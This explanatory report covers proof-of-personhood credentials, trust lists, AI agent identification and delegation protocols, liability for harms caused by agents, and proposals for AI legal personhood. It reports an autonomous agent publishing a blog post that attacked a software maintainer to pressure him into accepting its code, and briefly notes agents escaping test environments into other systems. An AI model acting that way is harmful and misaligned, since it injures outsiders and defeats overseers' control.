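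The World Foundation has its own interest in regulation because World sells checks that a live human is present. In *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a letter to US financial regulators, the foundation asked the agencies to recognise such checks. It also listed concentration in a few providers among the risks of digital credentials and asked the agencies not to endorse any one provider.

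### When a state cancels a credential

States need to cancel credentials when people die or thieves take their phones, but a government can use the same power to punish someone. Porcelli concedes that basing proof of personhood on state records gives the state a power that no platform has, because cancelling an identity record stops its holder from collecting tokens.

Stored tokens delay the effect of a cancellation. If the state cancels Ines's record on the 10th and her tokens expire on the 30th, she can keep using them for 20 days. If tokens lasted a year, she might have months to appeal. But a thief who had collected tokens with a stolen phone could also use them for months, so a longer lifetime protects criminals as well as critics. In the design without tokens, her phone must prove that the state has not cancelled her record. If a site checks against an up-to-date list, she could lose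 access at her next visit.

Unlinkability also limits what a government can do. It cannot see which forum posts a person wrote or block her from one forum alone. It can only cut her off from every site that requires the state's credential, and since it cannot see her posts, it needs another reason to single her out. A government could still do this to silence a known opponent.

Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, the researchers' summary of their age-check study, raises the same risk for mobile driving licences. The standard for these licences must allow revocation but does not specify how it works. American states already suspend licences for reasons unrelated to driving, such as unpaid child support. If a website accepted only a valid mobile licence as proof of age, a suspension could also bar an adult from the site. Issuers could avoid this by keeping the right to drive separate from the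 proof of age.

### Apple, Google and Cloudflare

A device maker in effect becomes an issuer when websites accept a genuine device as a sign that the visitor is not a bot. Since 2022, iPhones and Macs have been able to skip some CAPTCHAs by presenting Privacy Pass tokens, which an issuer such as Cloudflare blind-signs after Apple confirms that the hardware is genuine. A room full of iPhones controlled by a script would pass this check. Someone whose device cannot get a token sees a CAPTCHA instead. Programs now solve most CAPTCHAs, so sites have a growing reason to remove that alternative. If they did, device makers would decide which machines can open those sites.

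In 2023, engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let any website check whether a visitor's browser and device were genuine and unmodified. A third party, such as the maker of the operating system, would have signed the result. The makers of the rival browsers Firefox, Brave and Vivaldi opposed it. Critics objected that whoever signed the results could refuse to vouch for a new browser or one that its user had altered.

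Google's engineers had considered withholding the answer from a small share of visits at random. If browsers withheld it from 5 per cent, a shop that turned away everyone without it would lose 5 per cent of its genuine customers, so the shop would have a reason to keep admitting visitors who lacked it. This protection depended on Google keeping the share above zero. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower tool for Android apps that display web content.

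People who use independent phone operating systems already face this problem in apps. Apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone runs a version of Android that Google has certified. Google has not certified GrapheneOS, a security-focused system based on Android, so some apps that depend on the service don't run on GrapheneOS phones. The phone's hardware can also confirm which system is installed, but each app maker must choose to accept that evidence. A Pixel 10 owner who installed GrapheneOS would presumably also lose the ability to take signed photographs, because Google issues camera certificates only to phones with an unmodified system.

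### Getting onto the C2PA list

C2PA publishes its standard, and anyone can use free software to sign a picture with their own key. But an app that relies on C2PA's official list will show that signer as unrecognised.

To pass the security evaluation and get a listed certificate, a small maker has to build protected storage for the keys, document its security and be ready to revoke certificates. If this work cost $500,000, a company that sold ten million phones would spend five cents per phone, while one that sold 5,000 specialist cameras would spend $100 per camera.

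Freelance photographers cannot join the official list as individuals, because it covers signing products, not people. A freelancer needs an approved phone or camera, and sometimes a paid licence. An agency that knows her could accept her own key, since the standard lets apps use additional lists. IPTC already keeps one for news publishers. But an app that used only the official list would not recognize her key as trusted.

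Google, Adobe and Sony help to run C2PA and also make products that sign under it, so they have a say in rules that apply to them and to smaller competitors. Large signers are also hard to remove. Browser makers, who keep similar lists for websites, dropped the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar within days of learning in 2011 that hackers had broken into it. Google decided in 2017 to stop trusting Symantec, a much larger authority that had issued certificates carelessly, but the process took until October 2018. This was partly because Symantec's failings were less urgent than a break-in, and partly because so many websites depended on it. C2PA would face a similar difficulty with Google, because removing Google's certificates would cast doubt on every photograph that Pixel 10 phones had signed.

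### Which checks would limit this power?

Open standards let a newcomer build a compatible product, but they do not require anyone to accept it. C2PA and Privacy Pass are both open standards, but in both, whoever chooses the accepted keys holds the deciding power.

Audits can catch an issuer that cheats on a large scale. Suppose an issuer says it has enrolled 100,000 people and gives each of them 30 blind tokens a month. It should sign no more than 3 million a month, so if websites together receive more than that, the issuer has broken its limit. But if people spend only half their tokens, the issuer could sign 5,000 extra ones for the landowner without pushing the total near 3 million. An auditor therefore also has to inspect enrolment and check that the people listed exist.

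Porcelli leaves open who should maintain the list of personhood issuers and suggests an EU-wide list, national lists or one for each site. With an EU-wide list, one decision could remove a dishonest issuer everywhere, but a mistaken or political decision could also remove an honest one everywhere. With national lists, governments might protect their own issuers. If each site chose for itself, small sites would probably copy the default from Cloudflare or their software supplier. A public body could reduce the danger of a single list by publishing its reasons and hearing appeals, while keeping the power to suspend an issuer immediately if someone stole its key.

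Legal limits on when a site may demand proof would reduce every issuer's power at once. If a government cancels Ines's credential, she can still comment in a consultation that also accepts paper submissions. Adler and colleagues urge governments to decide where services should accept a personhood credential in place of an identity document. Georgia Tech's researchers want age-check companies to disclose, in machine-readable form, every other company that receives a visitor's data.

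Current American age laws mostly create demand for proof of age rather than limit it, and their safeguards differ by state. Minocha and colleagues report that Florida requires covered websites to offer an anonymous check by an American-owned company that may not keep personal information. South Dakota makes it a crime to keep or sell such data. Tennessee requires providers to keep supposedly anonymised records for at least seven years and websites to recheck visitors after an hour.

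## Who answers for what an AI agent does?

Issuers and trust lists determine who can get a credential, but not who answers when the holder hands it to a program. AI agents already shop, write code and publish posts for their principals, the people or organisations for whom they act. If an agent orders the wrong goods or publishes a lie, holding someone to account for it takes five things:

- knowing who is behind the act
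- knowing what that person authorised
- a record that both sides can check
- a way to stop the agent
- somebody whom a court can order to pay

A shop that deals with a company's buyer usually has all five, because the buyer has a name, an employer and a signed order form, but a website that an agent visits may detect only a browser and a network address.

### Signing an agent's requests

Browsers and crawlers have long identified themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Any program can copy another's string. Some sites check network addresses instead, but many agents run on rented servers, so an address may show only which cloud company owns the machine.

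Web Bot Auth, a protocol that an IETF working group is drafting, uses digital signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent signs a short text that names the site it is contacting and gives a creation time and an expiry time.
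3. It sends the signature together with the web address of the key.
4. The site fetches the key, checks the signature, and can then admit, limit or block all traffic linked to that web address.

The signed text names the site, so a shop that receives a request cannot reuse the signature at another shop. The signature's expiry time limits how long anyone can replay it at the same shop.

The site can confirm only that whoever controls the web address approved the key. Meunier and Major state that this does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents, and they advise against giving individual users their own keys because that would make people easy to track. If someone steals a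 key, the operator can remove it from the published page, but a site that has stored a copy will accept the key until the copy expires.

Meunier and Major also warn sites not to infer anything from a missing signature, because most web requests have none. The draft dates from 1 September 2026 and is not yet a standard.

### Binding the user, the agent and the task

Someone harmed by an AI agent usually needs to know whose instructions it was following. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a way to show this, building on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons. Porcelli describes the proposal as an accountable way for a person to delegate to an agent and restrict what it does.

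The design uses three signed statements. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation, links the two and lists what the agent may do and for how long. A service checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation refers to this user and agent, and refuses any request outside the list.

The difficult part is writing the list of permissions. Software cannot check whether an action falls under "sort out my flooded kitchen", but it can check "buy one dehumidifier for at most €300 before Friday". The agent keeps asking the user questions if the permissions are too narrow, while her signature covers purchases she would have refused if they are too broad.

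Industry groups are working on similar designs. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* lists the questions a service faces: which agent has arrived, who sent it, and whether that person authorised what it is trying to do. KYA-OS adds identity and delegation to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The identity company Vouched developed it and donated it to the foundation.

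Payments need more precise permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the goods and the price. If the agent will shop while she is away, she signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions in advance. The card network receives a separate payment mandate showing that an agent took part. These records matter because disputes over card payments often depend on whether the cardholder authorised the payment.

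### World's AgentKit

World's AgentKit proves that a unique person stands behind an agent, but not who that person is. World launched a test version in March 2026, according to Snow's *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. It works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Coinbase's Erik Reppel said in that article that payments are the "how" of agents' commerce and identity is the "who", but "who" is misleading because the merchant does not learn the person's identity.

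The agent needs a cryptocurrency wallet, which is a pair of keys and not an identity wallet of the EU kind. Its owner registers the wallet once in AgentBook, a program on World's blockchain that links wallet addresses to verified people. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, notes that the owner must have passed the Orb's iris scan. The search service Exa accepts the result, and Exa's *What is AgentKit?* gives the steps:

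1. An agent without an Exa account asks for a search. Exa replies that payment is required and includes a challenge.
2. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's key.
3. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous ID for the person who registered it.
4. If that person has free searches left, Exa runs the search. If not, the agent has to pay in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

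If the allowance were 100 searches, someone who opened 1,000 ordinary accounts could get 100,000 free searches. Registering 1,000 agents would still get that person only 100, unless they rented other people's World IDs.

AgentKit seems to give less privacy than the site-specific pseudonyms that World uses elsewhere, because two services can match an owner by her wallet address. Exa's check confirms that a person has lent her identity to the agent, but not what she allowed it to do.

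World has since extended the system to ready-made agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*. Agents can also ask the verified person to approve a step, as *World ID Expands Human Verification for AI Agents and Apps* describes. The table compares what each mechanism contributes.

| Need | Web Bot Auth | Signed delegation | Payment mandate | AgentKit |
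|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the act | Whoever controls a web address | The user, by name if the credential includes one | The payer, whom the payment company knows | One unnamed person |
| What they authorised | No | Yes | Yes, for a purchase | No |
| Record | Signed requests, if the site keeps them | Signed permissions | Signed terms of the purchase | Signed challenge and the registration |
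| Way to stop the agent | Site blocks the address | User cancels, or the permission expires | Mandate expires or the payment company refuses | Service blocks the person's ID |
| Somebody to pay | No | The user, if named and able to pay | Payer, shop or payment company, depending on the fault | No |

### One purchase

Ines's kitchen is still damp after the flood, and she asks an assistant run by a software company to buy a dehumidifier.

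1. The assistant turns her request into an intent mandate for one dehumidifier, costing at most €300 and arriving by Friday. Ines reads it and her phone signs it. The mandate includes the assistant's public key, so another program cannot use it.
2. The assistant visits a shop and signs its requests. The shop recognises the software company's web address and lets the assistant in.
3. The assistant chooses a model at €279. The shop signs an offer that lists the model, the price and the delivery date.
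4. The assistant signs the offer too and sends it to a payment company with the mandate.
5. The payment company checks the signatures, compares the offer with the mandate, makes sure that nobody has already used the mandate, and pays.

The shop needs Ines's delivery address but not her credit history or identity record. If something goes wrong, the signed documents narrow down who was at fault.

| What went wrong | What the documents show | Who would most likely answer |
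|---|---|---|
| Ines paid €379 | The offer exceeded the mandate | The payment company, which should have refused it |
| The shop sent a fan heater | The offer was for a dehumidifier | The shop |
| The assistant ordered a humidifier | The offer did not match the mandate | The software company, and the payment company if it could have noticed |
| The assistant chose a noisy, unreliable model | Everything matched | Ines, unless the shop takes returns or the software company promised better |

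Contracts and consumer law could change these answers. In the last case, the signatures even count against Ines because they prove that she authorised a purchase of this kind, although the mandate is weaker evidence of what she wanted.

### The same purchase through a sub-agent

Now suppose the assistant passes the job to a purchasing agent from another company, which negotiates with the shop's own sales agent. Fayad (2026) used a similar chain in *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, a presentation to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. He argued that today's identity systems were not designed for chains that cross several companies.

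The assistant signs a new mandate that lets the purchasing agent buy one dehumidifier for no more than €290 by tonight. The payment company then has to check the whole chain back to Ines. Every signature must be valid, no link may have expired, and none may grant more than the link before it. If the assistant tried to give the purchasing agent €500 to spend, the check would fail.

Limits on each link do not limit total spending. If the assistant gave the same €290 mandate to three purchasing agents to see which found the best price, all three might buy. Each order would be within the limit, but Ines would owe up to €870. A payment company could prevent this by counting all orders against her original mandate, but only if all three agents paid through that company.

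Cancellation has a similar weakness. If Ines cancels at noon and the purchasing company checks for cancellations at half past each hour, an order at 12.15 would still go through.

Ines has a contract only with the software company, so she would claim from it, and it could then claim from the purchasing company. This works as long as each company knows whom it hired. If the assistant had hired an anonymous agent that carried only proof that a unique person was behind it, the software company would have nobody to pursue and would bear the loss itself.

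Fayad found no standard that covers the whole chain. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains one of the sign-in protocols, presented its work on agent identity in *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*. Smaller proposals each cover one link. For example, *Verified Human Root* (Zagarella, 2026) drafts a common format for attesting that a system has verified a human. It is one person's submission to the IETF and has no formal standing.

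### A limit or a defendant

An anonymous proof of personhood lets a service limit or ban all of one person's agents. The idea is older than AI agents. Porcelli cites Nymble, a system that let sites block abusive anonymous visitors without learning their network addresses. But if an agent defamed someone, the victim would get only a code, not the name of a person to sue.

A verified name gives her someone to sue, but it doesn't limit how many agents one person can run, because the same person can register ten companies and run agents under each name. A state identity record could do both, but it would identify Ines to every service her assistant visited.

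Whether it is enough to ban an agent's owner without knowing their name depends on who suffers the harm. When people abuse free trials, the service loses money, and it can protect itself by refusing or charging them without learning their names. When an agent defames or defrauds an outsider, banning its owner does little for the victim, who needs compensation and a correction from someone.

### Who pays under current law

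AI systems have no legal duties of their own. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that legislators and courts have classified them as objects wherever they have decided the matter. When an object causes harm, courts normally look for a responsible person, such as the maker of a faulty product or the owner of an animal.

Courts can apply this to software without new legislation. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal disagreed. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the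 harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. But the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a false blog post or a bad purchase would usually fall outside it.

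Some scholars argue that there is a "responsibility gap" when an AI system does something that neither its maker nor its user intended or could have predicted. The main candidates for liability are then the operator, who set the agent's task and can switch it off, and the developer, who can change the model for everyone and is more likely to have money to compensate victims. Making operators liable gives them a reason to supervise their agents, but it helps victims only if they can find the operator. Developers are easier to find, but a developer who had to pay for every misuse would probably demand identity documents from all its users, which would remove the privacy that anonymous credentials are meant to protect. People can also run freely downloadable models without contacting the developer.

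### Sealed names and deposits

A number plate lets anyone report a car while only the authorities can look up its owner. Cryptographers have worked on a digital equivalent since the 1990s, and a service could apply it to agents:

1. Ines gets a credential from an issuer that knows her name.
2. When she registers her agent with a service, her phone encrypts her name so that only a designated body can read it. The phone adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches the credential.
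3. The service stores the encrypted name, which it cannot read, next to its record of what the agent does.
4. If the agent harms someone, the victim asks a court to order the body to decrypt the name.

The scheme could make abuse harder by dividing the key among five organisations and requiring any three to cooperate to use it. A government that controlled three of them could still unmask its critics, so Ines's anonymity would depend on honest courts. The scheme also needs an issuer that knows people's names. World's iris check does not establish a name, so a court order could not reveal one.

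Renting weakens this remedy too, because the court would learn who lent the credential, not who used it. That might discourage lending, but someone who rented out a credential for a few dollars probably could not pay damages.

A deposit gives a victim something to claim without revealing a name. The owner pays it when she registers an agent and loses it if an arbitrator finds that the agent broke the rules. It deters a fraud only if:

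*p × d > v*

Fraud loses money on average when *pd* > *v*, where *d* is the deposit, *p* is the chance of losing it, and *v* is what the fraud earns. If a fake order earns $40 and cheats lose their deposit half the time, the deposit must be more than $80. That deposit would barely compensate a victim who had lost $20,000. Requiring $20,000 from everyone would exclude most ordinary users, so deposits suit small, frequent abuses better than rare, serious ones.

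Insurance could cover larger losses. An insurer would know the owner's name and pay the victims, while services would see only proof that the agent was insured. The insurer would also have a reason to refuse careless owners or charge them more. But it would become another private body that decides who may use an agent.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. The assistant takes screenshots of the page a customer is viewing and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. All data exchanged with Amazon passes through the customer's own browser. Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites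 Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not the customers had. The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August. The US anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They treated the assistant as a tool and the customer as the one who accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for simply using an AI browser.

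The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The result could differ for an agent that contacts a site from its developer's own servers, as many do. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn and won an appeal under the same statute, but later accepted a judgment for breach of contract that included $500,000 in damages. On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block Perplexity, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

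Proof of personhood would have changed little, because Amazon already had its customers' names, addresses and payment details. A signed delegation would have proved that the customer wanted the assistant there, but Amazon argued that the customer's permission was not enough. Web Bot Auth would have given Amazon the reliable way to recognise the assistant that it wanted. But signing is voluntary, and a company that expects sites to block its agent has little reason to sign. To do so, Perplexity would need either a legal duty to identify the agent or a promise that Amazon would not exclude it as a result.

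The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to its *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. If a site could treat the use of any unapproved tool as hacking, it would gain much more control over the software its visitors use. A duty to identify agents could have a similar effect if sites then admitted only their own or their partners' agents.

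### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, The Shamblog).

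Nobody knew who owned the agent. Its operator came forward a few days later but stayed anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to software on its own. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. It had its own accounts and switched between several AI models. The operator apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown.

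Shambaugh therefore had an apology but no defendant. Each kind of credential would have helped him to a different degree, assuming that GitHub, the site where the agent proposed its code, had required it:

- *Web Bot Auth* would have helped least, because the operator could have published a key at an address he set up for the purpose.
- *AgentKit* would have let GitHub ban all the operator's agents, but it would not have removed the post or revealed his name.
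- *A named delegation* would have given Shambaugh someone to sue. If it had permitted only code contributions, it would also have shown that the post went beyond the agent's instructions.
- *A sealed name* would have protected the operator's privacy until a court decided that Shambaugh had a case.

A record of the agent's instructions would also have made it possible to check the operator's account. If he hadn't asked for the post, the record would have supported him, though he might still have been liable for letting an agent post to a blog unsupervised. Suing a developer would have been difficult, because several companies' models may have contributed to the agent's behaviour.

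Requiring a credential on GitHub alone would not have been enough, since the agent published its attack on a blog. The blog's host would also have had to require one, and such a rule would burden all anonymous bloggers, few of whom run agents.

AI developers also disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped test environments and entered other systems. Better identification would have done little to help the victims, because the developers already knew whose agents these were and an agent that breaks into a system does not present a credential. Secure test environments and complete logs would have helped more.

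### People as signatures

Companies increasingly sell human approval as a safeguard. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, lets developers require World ID approval partway through an agent's work, and Okta, which manages company logins, plans a product that checks whether a real person is behind an agent. The company Token introduced fingerprint approval for agents in October 2026, according to *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported that World was offering banks a combination of liveness checks and agent verification.

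A fingerprint proves that somebody touched a sensor, but not that she understood the request. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly, its owner needs 100 minutes a day to read them all. If she taps "approve" after three seconds each time, she spends ten minutes and has probably judged very little. Either way, the records would show that she agreed to everything.

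The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The risk is greatest at work, where an employer can decide how many approvals an employee must give in an hour. Idena's hired test-takers had already provided the human verification for accounts that operators controlled.

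Each approval would mean more if agents asked for fewer of them. An agent could take minor, reversible steps freely and ask only before it spends a large sum, publishes something under a person's name or deletes data. The log could also record what the agent showed the person and how long she looked at each request. If an employee had approved 1,000 payments in an hour, that record would be evidence against both her and the employer who set the pace.

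### Legal identity for AI systems

Some agents may have no principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If such an agent causes harm, the victim will have nobody to hold responsible.

Leibo and colleagues suggest treating an AI agent somewhat like a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear, the court can have the ship sold to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or order someone to stop its software. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it likes, so an agent could be sued and penalized without having a vote or being considered conscious. It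 would first need a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic key, so that people could identify it and serve it with legal papers.

Alexander and colleagues read the same legal tradition differently. In their view, a case against a ship or a cargo of wine gives the object no legal standing, but lets a court settle the claims of absent or unknown owners. On this reading, courts could seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person. The difference matters less to a victim, who in either case can recover only what the court can seize. A ship is valuable and has to be in one place, while an agent may own nothing and its software can run as copies in several countries at once.

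Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates companies and can abolish them, but it merely recognises human beings, whose basic rights do not depend on its permission. They call this recognition "legal identity". They think treating some future AI systems as objects could make the law incoherent, for example if people wanted to leave property to robot companions.

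Critics including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman worry that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that a state can already dissolve a company, so giving an AI the same kind of legal personhood would not create this problem. They argue that even if a system had a right to continued existence, US law would still allow a reversible shutdown that preserved its data. They do not think today's language models qualify for such rights.

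The company-style version is more relevant to compensating victims, but an owner could put an agent into a legal person with no assets, let it take risks and avoid paying the resulting claims. Legislators could require each such person to hold a minimum amount of money, like the deposit described above. They would then have to choose between a sum too small to cover serious harm and one that only large companies could afford.
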